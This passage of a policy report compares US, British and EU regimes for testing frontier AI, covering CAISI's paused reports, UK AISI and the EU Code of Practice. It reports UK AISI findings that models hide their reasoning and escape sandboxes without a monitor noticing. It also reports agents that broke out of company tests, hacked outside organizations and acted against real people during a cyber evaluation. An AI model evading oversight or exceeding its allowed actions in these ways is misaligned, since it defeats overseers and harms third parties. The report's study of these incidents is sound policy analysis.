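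The government may have found a real flaw that Anthropic then fixed. It may have overreacted to a competitor's warning, or used a warning to punish a company it was already fighting. The Brennan Center raised the last possibility and noted that the administration's allies deny it. Later that month, the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new models to trusted partners, and OpenAI did. This suggests that officials were worried about more than one company, although they had given Anthropic an ultimatum rather than a request. A short public finding on what the loophole allowed and whether Anthropic had closed it would have helped outsiders choose among these explanations.

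### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies until August 1 to agree on a voluntary framework for how developers hand over models. The White House said on August 3 that the framework was final, but did not disclose the document, its metrics or its start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Officials went over it the next day with selected companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Uninvited companies and allied governments had to guess what it said (Axios, 2026, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*).

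Much of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which cites several people briefed on the meetings. By their account, the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in each review, while the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit nearly finished models instead of early versions.

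The framework excludes open-weight models, although officials told the companies that they were considering extending it to them (Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*). One practical reason to include them is that no one can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Staff from the chip company Nvidia took part in the August discussions, and its chief executive, who champions open models, had met Trump and Lutnick the week before. Nvidia therefore had access to officials, but this doesn't show that it caused the exclusion. The administration also wanted American open models to compete with Chinese ones, and a month's delay would have made that harder.

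On August 7, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework's text, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority behind it. It asked for the same records on GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that the order created for using AI to find and repair software flaws. It sued on September 1, arguing that the executive branch was choosing who may release AI products without oversight from Congress or the public (Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026)).

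The science adviser's office soon produced 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. They revealed little except that Kratsios and the chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had joined the discussions (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but Cairncross's office later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

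### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. ABC News reports that his administration has not explained how it will check whether they comply. The government thus used classified tests to examine hacking by people, but left AI systems that act against their operators' wishes largely to the companies that build them.

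On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force after a meeting with the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026)). The same month, he named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as his AI czar. Reuters describes Clayton's job as coordinating federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI. Clayton also oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, so he has both a duty to promote the AI industry and authority over the agency with the largest role in deciding which AI products need review.

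CAISI's position remained unsettled. Reuters wrote in October that the center plays a role in the framework, although the order never mentions the center. The plan to move three of its senior officials to the White House also became public that month. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked the center's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring a small agency more attention and money. Both could happen, since the center could get more money and still be unable to publish.

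The White House told the Associated Press that Trump had also commissioned a report on AI risks from his council of science advisers. A published report could reopen the question of which dangers the government examines.

### How much of this is documented

Several of the most serious claims come from unnamed sources. The table separates these from claims supported by documents or public statements.

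| Episode | On the record | Reported without documents |
|---|---|---|
| Missing May announcement | The Commerce Department's page disappeared by May 11. | Someone told CAISI to remove it because of the coming order. |
| Pause on reports | The White House did not address the claim in its public statement, and no written instruction is public. | Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to pause. |
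| Restrictions on Anthropic | Commerce imposed them on June 12 and lifted them on June 30. | A warning from Amazon prompted them. |
| Framework | The order requires it, and the White House said it was final. | It excludes open models and leaves its main terms undefined. |
| Control of CAISI | The order gives CAISI no role, and the center has only an acting director. | Its officials report to the White House. |

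The account of the pause is fairly strong, even without a document. Budd took it seriously enough to write to the two officials who would have known if it was false, and CAISI has published no report on an American model since. The claim that an instruction explains the missing web page is weaker because it comes from only one person.

### The case for secrecy

The administration has good reasons to keep parts of the testing secret. Developers who know the questions on a benchmark can train a model to do badly on those questions and pass it off as harmless, and if they know the threshold, they can stop just below it. Criminals could use a public ranking of models by hacking ability to choose which one to steal or misuse. A report that a model has broken into widely used software is also dangerous until the maintainers have fixed the software.

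Companies want confidentiality because they give the government unreleased products, sometimes without safeguards. Testers may also ask about a model's design and training data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Since the program is voluntary, a company that expects leaks can refuse to join. The research service adds that collecting such details in federal systems could attract attackers, which is another reason for tight control.

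These arguments apply much more to test questions, thresholds, working attacks and trade secrets than to the rules of the program. The order classifies only the benchmarking process. An unnamed White House official conceded that the framework was not classified, but added that this did not oblige anyone to "broadcast" it. Publishing a list of the hazards under test, the criteria for choosing trusted partners and the steps for resolving a disagreement would help an attacker very little.

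### Three objections

Budd supported the order but objected to the halt on public reports. In a letter dated June 26, which Senator Budd's office (2026) released four days later, he praised the NSA's expertise and agreed that agencies must protect critical infrastructure. But he asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and the companies that build models and benchmarks, and he pointed to CAISI's reports on DeepSeek, which had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

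CAISI's next two reports were the kind Budd had praised. They may have been unrelated to his letter, since the GLM-5.2 report is dated July 8 and the testing must have started earlier. But they met only the part of his request that suited the administration, though his argument about the research ecosystem applies equally to American models.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to the concentration of power in the NSA, which it says both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that research centers with government contracts, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centers already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they do not depend on developers for money. The paper also recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners.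 Neither change would expose the benchmark, which makes this the most practical of the three objections. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would appoint the checkers and already pays for much of their work, so they would be better at catching technical errors than at resisting political pressure from the department.

The Brennan Center questions whether the agencies can do the job. CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and the White House wanted to cut its budget by another $700 million. The Treasury understands threats to banks but not AI in general. The center also asks who has the final say if testers and a developer still disagree after 30 days. The program is voluntary, so formally the developer does, but a company that had seen the June restrictions would hesitate to release a model against the government's wishes.

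*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, goes further and calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The order's text contradicts this, but the order was in force when the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes. Protect Democracy's complaint about missing legal authority also depends on whether the program is voluntary in practice, because a program needs far more authority from Congress if companies dare not decline it than if they can freely do so.

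### How secrecy can steer an agenda

Secrecy lets officials change a test without outsiders knowing. Suppose three companies' models score 58, 61 and 66 on a classified benchmark, and any model scoring above 60 must go through up to a month of review. If an official raises the threshold to 63, the second company avoids review and can release its model up to a month earlier than the third. There may be a sound technical reason for the change, or the second company may have allies in the White House.

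Officials can also release secret results selectively, when it helps them. For example, a secretary could announce that American models lead the world in cyber defense but withhold a finding that testers can break the models' safeguards in an afternoon. Testers who knew of the finding could be breaking the law if they disclosed it, and critics without access to it could not rebut the announcement.

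There is no public evidence that anyone has manipulated the new benchmark in these ways. But the arrangement does badly on the questions that help distinguish priority-setting from politicization. CAISI's testers cannot release an unwelcome result on their own authority. Outsiders cannot check whether officials would run the same test regardless of the result they expected, because they see neither the test nor the result. The order also gives testers no way to raise concerns about dangers other than hacking.

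### Biological risk and loss of control

Federal work on biological and chemical risks continued. NIST restarted its consortium's group on the subject four days before Trump signed the order, CAISI's mission still includes it, and the GLM-5.2 report included a test of whether the model would answer sensitive biology questions. Biological testing could also take place under the May agreements, since they cover all kinds of national security risks.

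The cyber threshold may also cover models that matter for biology, because the best models at hacking are often among the best at science. If Axios's sources are right, the framework refers to "national security risks" in general, which is broader than the order's wording. But the order allows limits on how the government uses the models it receives. Without the framework's text, outsiders cannot tell whether testers may spend part of the 30 days on biology.

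The order still gave cyber risks a dedicated benchmark, a threshold, a deadline and a clearinghouse, none of which it gave biological risks. With $10 million a year and no permanent director, CAISI could easily have moved biologists' time and computing power to urgent cyber work. No one can tell from the public record whether it did, because CAISI has not published spending or staff numbers for each hazard.

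CAISI's mission had already stopped covering loss of control as a general concern in 2025, and the order did not restore it. The cyber benchmark is still relevant to that risk, since an AI system would need hacking skills to break out of a secure network. But the order calls for measuring models' capabilities and not their tendencies, so two models could get identical scores even if one attacks other systems only when told to and the other does so whenever an attack would help it finish a task.

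A presidential memorandum of June 5 directs national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "steerable, and controllable". Officials therefore recognize the risk of losing control of AI they use themselves. They may also be testing for this risk in secret, under the May agreements or elsewhere. But the government has published no loss-of-control assessment of a leading American model since the order, so the public cannot tell whether officials are testing thoroughly or not at all.

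## Britain's AI Security Institute

On February 14, 2025, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), four months before the US government dropped "safety" from CAISI's name. British ministers also announced that the institute would not focus on bias, shortly before NIST cut "AI fairness" from its partner agreement. UK AISI and CAISI then diverged. UK AISI kept working on loss of control, and at the end of 2026 it was publishing test results on named American models, which CAISI had not done for about two years.

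### The change of name

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched the institute in November 2023, at an AI summit of 28 countries. A speaker in a parliamentary debate, recorded in Westminster Brief's *AI systems risks*, said the institute's job was to test new kinds of AI before and after release. The founding paper listed four subjects for testing: abilities that people could misuse, effects on society, the security of the systems, and loss of control.

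Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that followed, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, says the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the serious risks. The institute would work with the defense ministry's science laboratory, and a new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office (the interior ministry).

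Kyle argued that a government's main job is to protect its citizens. The government also expected people to use AI more if they trusted it, which would help the economy grow. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected what the institute already did. He had said in Munich that the institute's work "won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

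If both men were right, the institute had little work on bias to drop, but Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* describes the announcement as the end of an existing focus. The founding paper partly supports Computing's account because it has a heading for effects on society, but that doesn't show how many people worked on the subject. The article also noted that Britain had just declined to sign a pact in Paris on inclusive and ethical AI, and suggested that the government was following the American lead.

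Ten days after Munich, Kyle told Parliament that an international panel of scientists had warned that risks may come "from the models themselves" and not only from malicious users (Parallel Parliament, 2025). He said Britain could not ignore this, and gave the institute a leading role in testing models from any country, "open or closed". CAISI's later mission, by contrast, mentions covert behavior only in adversaries' systems. A British tester who wanted to check an American model for deception could cite the minister's statement in support.

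### The critics

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, was disappointed. Its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, said in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* that the government seemed to be pivoting from "safety" to "national security". The AI Now Institute, an American research group, worried about the defense partnership. Its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* took the partnership as a sign that Britain was turning to frontier models for defense, where the models' weaknesses could endanger national security.

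Ministers generally say that other bodies deal with everyday harms. In October 2025, Baroness Lloyd told the House of Lords that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, under rules that include equality law (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). By this reasoning, whoever enforces equality law should handle an employer's hiring software, and UK AISI can spend its time on dangers that require secret knowledge to assess.

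But the other bodies may not be doing the work. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls the legal landscape "patchy and confused", with no single body to coordinate it. The parliamentary committee heard about systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately harm Black and minority ethnic people, and systems that flag workers for discipline without reasonable cause. It also found that developers can too easily pass liability to the organizations that use their systems, even though those organizations are often badly placed to spot the risks.

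This last finding matters for the testing agenda because, if a thousand employers use products built on one biased model, a tester with early access could find the fault once, before release, while regulators would have to find it in each product separately. UK AISI is one of the few bodies with that access. Still, ministers openly announced the decision to leave bias out, and critics could dispute it, so it looks more like priority-setting than politicization.

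### What stopped, what continued and what grew

| Subject | After the renaming |
|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | No longer a focus, and absent from the list of serious risks that Baroness Lloyd gave in October 2025 |
| Crime | Grew, with a new team |
| Cyberattacks | Grew, with a series of harder tests in 2026 |
| Chemical and biological risks | Continued |
| Loss of control | Continued, with the monitoring of AI agents as a priority |
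| Influence on people | Continued, with work on persuasion and on whether AI systems admit what they are |

AISI kept studying AI's effects on society after it dropped bias. Its website features a set of large experiments, published in *Science*, on how conversational AI persuades people. In June 2026 it released RealityTest, which checks whether AI systems disclose their identity when a user asks, using text and speech in five languages. AISI files this work under "Human Influence". Like the CAISI researchers who study cheating agents as a measurement problem, British staff could continue some socially sensitive work under a heading that ministers had not ruled out.

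AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* sums up two years of testing on more than 30 frontier systems. The government's summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes "huge strides" in safeguards. The time red-teamers needed to find a general-purpose jailbreak rose about 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours. But they could still get past the safeguards of every system. The summary includes both results, so readers can judge for themselves even if a minister quotes only the first or a critic only the second.

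### Systems that are harder to monitor

The institute's main recent work on loss of control is on monitoring AI agents. Companies increasingly use agents for long tasks, and often have a second AI model check an agent's actions and the reasoning it writes as it works. An agent is "monitorable" to the extent that these checks would catch it doing something wrong.

In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues warned in *Loss of Oversight* that this kind of oversight was likely to erode, drawing on 25 interviews with experts in companies, government, charities and universities. UK AISI then tracked the problem in its tests of unreleased models and published the results on December 2, 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In the abstract of the technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that many of the properties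 that make monitoring possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

A Chinese news account, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures:

- OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out any steps that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. A monitor that reads written reasoning would have nothing to read.
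- Recent models were better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when testers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over very long texts.
- In the weakest of several simulated sandboxes (closed environments meant to contain an agent), 45 percent of the escape attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions. For earlier models the figure was below 15 percent.

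The 45 percent figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. Anthropic had supplied a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the testers had told it to escape. The results show what models can do when instructed, but are little evidence of how often they would do it unprompted. Monitors caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

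### The cyber test

A day earlier, the institute had published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which covers its hardest "cyber range", a simulated company network that models try to break into. Two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The range's designers had not planted a way in. The first model to complete the institute's test on a small, weakly defended network had done so only in April.

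*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organizations must reassess their resilience now. The testers had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what an ordinary customer could do, as UK AISI stated at the start of its post.

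The pause at CAISI kept findings like this from the American public. UK AISI published it without instructions for carrying out the attack, so at least some results on dangerous abilities can be published without helping attackers much. In the institute's hacking tests, the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind closed models. Open models were six to ten months behind through most of 2025.

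The institute has also published bad news about itself. In August 2026 it disclosed that AI agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, beyond what their task allowed. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring. By October 1 it could restart most of its evaluations, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

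### Why Britain and Washington diverged

Money explains some of the difference. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, while Narayan, the minister for AI, put UK AISI's technical staff at over a hundred in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). The latest British Budget added £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defenses and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), but that figure doesn't show how much the institute will get. Money also doesn't explain CAISI's silence about American models, since CAISI had dozens of unpublished evaluations.

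Distance from politicians explains even less, since on paper the British testers are about as close to the head of government as critics fear CAISI's will be. In July 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham moved UK AISI from the technology department into the structure of his own office, which also houses a new AI Taskforce. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) describes the Taskforce's remit as improving public services and unlocking growth. In September Jade Leung became both vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the Taskforce (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)).

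Both countries rely on companies to volunteer their models, and OpenAI and Anthropic cooperate with both, so access agreements do not clearly separate the two countries either. A British minister told the Lords in June that UK AISI was one of a handful of organizations with access to Mythos and Fable before release (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The institute publishes results on these companies' models and still gets new ones, so confidentiality probably does not fully explain CAISI's silence, although the two sets of agreements may differ. UK AISI does not always name a model or its developer. The monitoring report uses only the name "DERWENT" for a model that escaped unnoticed in 32 percent of its attempts.

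National interest probably matters more. CAISI has to resist foreign regulation of American technology, while the British government has fewer leading developers of its own to protect. It does seek partnerships with American developers, however. In the press release that renamed the institute, the government also announced a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services and promised to seek more such deals.

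Staff in Britain also seem freer to choose their research questions. Researchers at UK AISI predicted in May that oversight would erode, measured it over the following months and published an unwelcome result. Regular publication protects that freedom because outsiders would notice if the institute stopped publishing. It published at least five posts between May 21 and June 30, 2026. By contrast, the June pause at CAISI became public only through a leak.

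### The institute's weak points

These practices have no firm basis in law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that UK AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The committee, made up of MPs from three parties, found ten gaps in British law and policy, including the lack of statutory powers to obtain models.

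Ministers have moved slowly on giving the institute statutory powers. When asked about such powers in July 2025, a minister replied that most AI should be regulated at the point of use (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). By August 2026, after AI agents had escaped from tests, Narayan was willing to consider compulsory testing, according to ITPro's *Reports*. The institute wrote in October that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" (AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026)). That caution may be sensible for a body that depends on companies' goodwill, but this dependence could also make its staff reluctant to publish something a company would hate.

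The US government can also interrupt the supply of models, as it did in June 2026 when it cut off foreigners' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A law requiring companies to hand over their models would be hard to enforce against an American firm under orders from its own government to withhold them.

Such a law would not protect the institute from British ministers either. On November 29, 2026, UK AISI wrote to Burnham that AI abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it called this highly uncertain. It also warned of "significant limitations" in current safety methods (*Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, The Straits Times, 2026). Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, and his office published it that afternoon. Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026)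 transcribes the session.

The letter was frank and released quickly, but it also suited Burnham, who was about to make AI safety the main theme of Britain's G20 presidency. A letter calling the danger exaggerated would have been less useful to him. UK AISI is part of the Cabinet Office and has no statutory independence that would let it publish such a letter over his objection.

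## The European Union's list of risks that companies must assess

The European Union (EU) makes the developers of the most powerful models test for dangers themselves, and it sets out the main dangers in a document. That document is harder to change than the British institute's agenda, from which the government removed bias with an announcement at a conference, or CAISI's mission, which the US Commerce Department rewrote in a press release. The underlying law is the AI Act of 2024, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office.

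### What the law requires

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models concern "systemic risk", which is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. It may harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights (including privacy and freedom from discrimination) or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the main threshold in Biden's order.

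The developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft and attack. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's newsletter, these duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. Developers generally have until August 2, 2027, to make older models comply.

The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025. Companies may sign the Code or comply with the Act another way. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the benefit of signing as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume a company that follows the Code also follows the Act. But according to the Code, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed.

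As CSET explains, signatories must always assess four risks:

- **Weapons of mass destruction:** the model makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents much easier or more harmful.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offense:** the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on critical infrastructure.
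- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The first three risks match the dangers that Biden's 2023 order singled out. The fourth overlaps with misinformation, which Trump's Action Plan directed NIST to remove from its framework.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. The Code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives examples to consider, including risks to non-discrimination, privacy, the environment and democratic processes. But a company must fully assess one of these only if it concludes that its model poses the risk and that the risk is systemic.

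### How discrimination left the compulsory list

Work on the Code began on September 30, 2024, with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society, according to Agence Europe's *EU AI Office launches work on its code of practice*. The Commission appointed independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting. Their first draft, in November 2024, named six systemic risks.

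| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Named | Always assess |
| Cyber offense | Named | Always assess |
| Loss of control | Named | Always assess |
| Manipulation | Named, as "persuasion and manipulation" | Always assess, as "harmful manipulation" |
| Automated AI research | Named separately | Part of loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | Named | An example to consider |

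The European Commission published the second draft on December 19, 2024. It split the list into systemic risks and a weaker group, "additional risks for consideration", which included risks to fundamental rights. The third draft followed in March 2025. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights group CDT, found that it listed discrimination and privacy among the optional risks. Accounts differ on which of the two drafts moved discrimination to the weaker group, but the group itself first appeared in the December draft.

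That date matters because Trump had not yet returned to office. The third draft did appear soon after Britain dropped bias and the same month NIST cut "AI fairness" from its partner agreement, so it fits a wider trend. But there is no public evidence that Washington or an EU member state asked the drafters to demote discrimination.

The drafters gave a legal reason. In a statement published with the final Code, they wrote that the core of the Act's definition of systemic risk is that the risk must be specific to the most advanced abilities. Discrimination is hard to fit into this definition because much weaker models also mark down job applicants with foreign names. The Code counts a model's reach only as a contributing factor, so a bias does not qualify just because a popular model exposes millions of people to it.

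CDT called this reading too narrow, pointing out that recital 110, in the Act's introductory text, mentions harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk. Recitals help people interpret a law but are not binding on their own, so both sides had a serious argument. The drafters' test is also less clear-cut than it looks, because manipulation stayed on the compulsory list even though weaker models can produce propaganda too. The drafters could reply that advanced models are much better at tailoring a message to its target, but an advanced model that runs a whole hiring process could also discriminate in ways that an older one could not.

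In the 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025), civil society groups that had taken part in drafting the Code warned that outside assessors would examine only the risks that a company had identified. A company that left discrimination off its list would therefore face no independent test for it. The letter also cites a report by the news service MLex that EU legislators had expressed "great concern" about the Code. CAIDP, a policy group that had joined three of the four working groups, complained that the third draft moved further from the Act's protection of fundamental rights.

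Some companies wanted a shorter list. In *EU AI Act* (2025), Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models, called two of the compulsory categories "most problematic" and worried about the effects on smaller developers. The final Code disappointed both camps by keeping all four categories and leaving discrimination among the examples. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) calls the result a compromise, but notes that the four compulsory risks largely reflect traditional AI safety concerns, with barely any mention of fundamental rights.

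The drafters could point out that the Act has separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, including hiring. British ministers made a similar argument when they left bias to other regulators. However, the EU has since postponed the main rules for hiring and similar high-risk uses to December 2027. Until then, a biased model can go unassessed under the Code, and those rules won't apply to the products built on it.

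### Who chooses the tests and thresholds

The Code dictates four subjects, but companies design the tests. They must use state-of-the-art methods, and the Code's examples include red-teaming, question sets, simulations and experiments on how much a model helps people. Testers must try as hard to draw out a dangerous ability as a real attacker would. They must also do some open-ended testing to look for unexpected behavior. For most risks, the Code treats 20 business days as an appropriate length for an evaluation.

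Companies also set their own thresholds for each of the four risks. They define measurable levels of ability, including at least one that their model has not yet reached, and explain which levels they consider acceptable. Suppose two companies each give thirty novices a model, and in both tests nine novices write a workable plan for making a toxic agent. If the first company has set its limit at eight workable plans and the second at twenty, the first must add safeguards before release and the second can go ahead. Both may be following the Code if they can justify their limits and safety margins to the AI Office.

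The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) left out performance indicators, a possible check on this freedom, and relied on stricter reporting instead. Companies send the AI Office an unredacted description of their methods, but EU rules keep much of what they submit confidential, so the public cannot easily compare companies' limits.

The Code gives outside testers more protection. A company must bring in independent evaluators before release, unless its model is no more dangerous than one already judged safe or a proper search finds nobody qualified. After release, it must give some independent evaluators free access, including to versions with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against them if they follow the rules, and it can delay publication of their findings for no more than 30 business days unless publication would make an attack easier.

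### What the Commission can enforce

Until August 2, 2026, the AI Office could advise companies but not punish them. It can now demand documents, test models, order a company to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, have a model restricted or withdrawn. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

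The Office has few people to use these powers. Just before enforcement began, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit in charge had 36 people. UK AISI is much larger, although it has no enforcement duties. The Code's drafters had urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and recruit as aggressively as the British did. WSGR Data Advisor notes that the Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", which also suits a small staff.

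The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports more than 30 recipients. *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (Nemko Digital, 2026), which summarizes a Euractiv report, says that the 30 or more requests were about copyright and that the safety questions went to a smaller group of leading developers. The Commission asked these developers how they prevent people or other AI systems from stealing their models, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release.

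These questions fit cyber offense and loss of control, the risks in the news that summer, much better than they fit discrimination. But the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions "threats to fundamental rights" alongside the four compulsory risks. The Commission could therefore ask about discrimination without changing the Code, but whether it does is a political choice about enforcement.

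### The agents that escaped from tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report relayed in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

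On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that the investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

Any case will depend on the Act's scope. The Act exempts research, testing and development, and both incidents happened during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) repeats the main arguments from Euronews. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to testing and that its drafters had not foreseen agents escaping during development. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Office would not police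 testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) also reports a broader claim by the Commission, that companies must manage systemic risks from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. The Code supports this, because signatories acknowledge that they should take measures throughout a model's life, including before release. OpenAI and Anthropic will therefore find it awkward to argue that testing did not concern the Commission. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Act's legal reach, and Scannell's objection is about the law. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product goes on the market. He sees no consensus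 on models still in testing.

The Commission may be in a stronger position on incident reports. In May, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file the report that the Act required afterward.

Google and Meta have had similar incidents, but the reported investigations concern only OpenAI and Anthropic. The reason may be ordinary, since Google disclosed its case later, in September, and the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in the summer that the Commission had left some developers out of its first requests because it was already in close contact with them. If the Commission published criteria for opening a case, outsiders could check whether it treats companies with similar incidents alike.

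### What a written list changes

The EU's list has been steadier than the American one. Since July 2025, the EU has kept the same four risks, while the US government has created a cyber benchmark but no equivalent for loss of control, and has paused CAISI's public reports. To drop one of the four risks, a commissioner would have to reopen a text that took nine months to write, in front of the groups that fought over it. However, seventeen months is a short time to judge by, and EU legislators did delay other parts of the Act.

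A fixed list also makes the drafting stage more important, because the risks that are compulsory in the final text are likely to stay compulsory for years. Discrimination was taken off the compulsory list before most citizens had heard of the Code. The process was fairly open, with successive drafts, published objections and a legal reason that others could dispute, so it does well on the first question about an agenda. But the groups that objected could not vote on the result, and the drafters answered to the Commission rather than to an electorate.

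The list has held up well so far, since it included loss of control a year before agents escaped from company tests. The rules around it are becoming outdated faster. The drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the safety chapter, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years. The AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 people, so it could not examine that many models closely and would have to choose among them, much as CAISI and UK AISI do.

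When companies draw up their own lists of risks under the Code, they must take account of information from the AI Office and from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts that advises the office. In October the panel warned Virkkunen that many incidents might be going unreported and that more capable models tend to drift further from their intended goals. The Code's drafters recommended reviewing it regularly, perhaps every two years, and making emergency changes only in rare cases. On that schedule the next review would come in mid-2027, when the groups that want discrimination back on the compulsory list and the companies that want a shorter list could try again.

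## Team B, 1976: a red team chosen for its views

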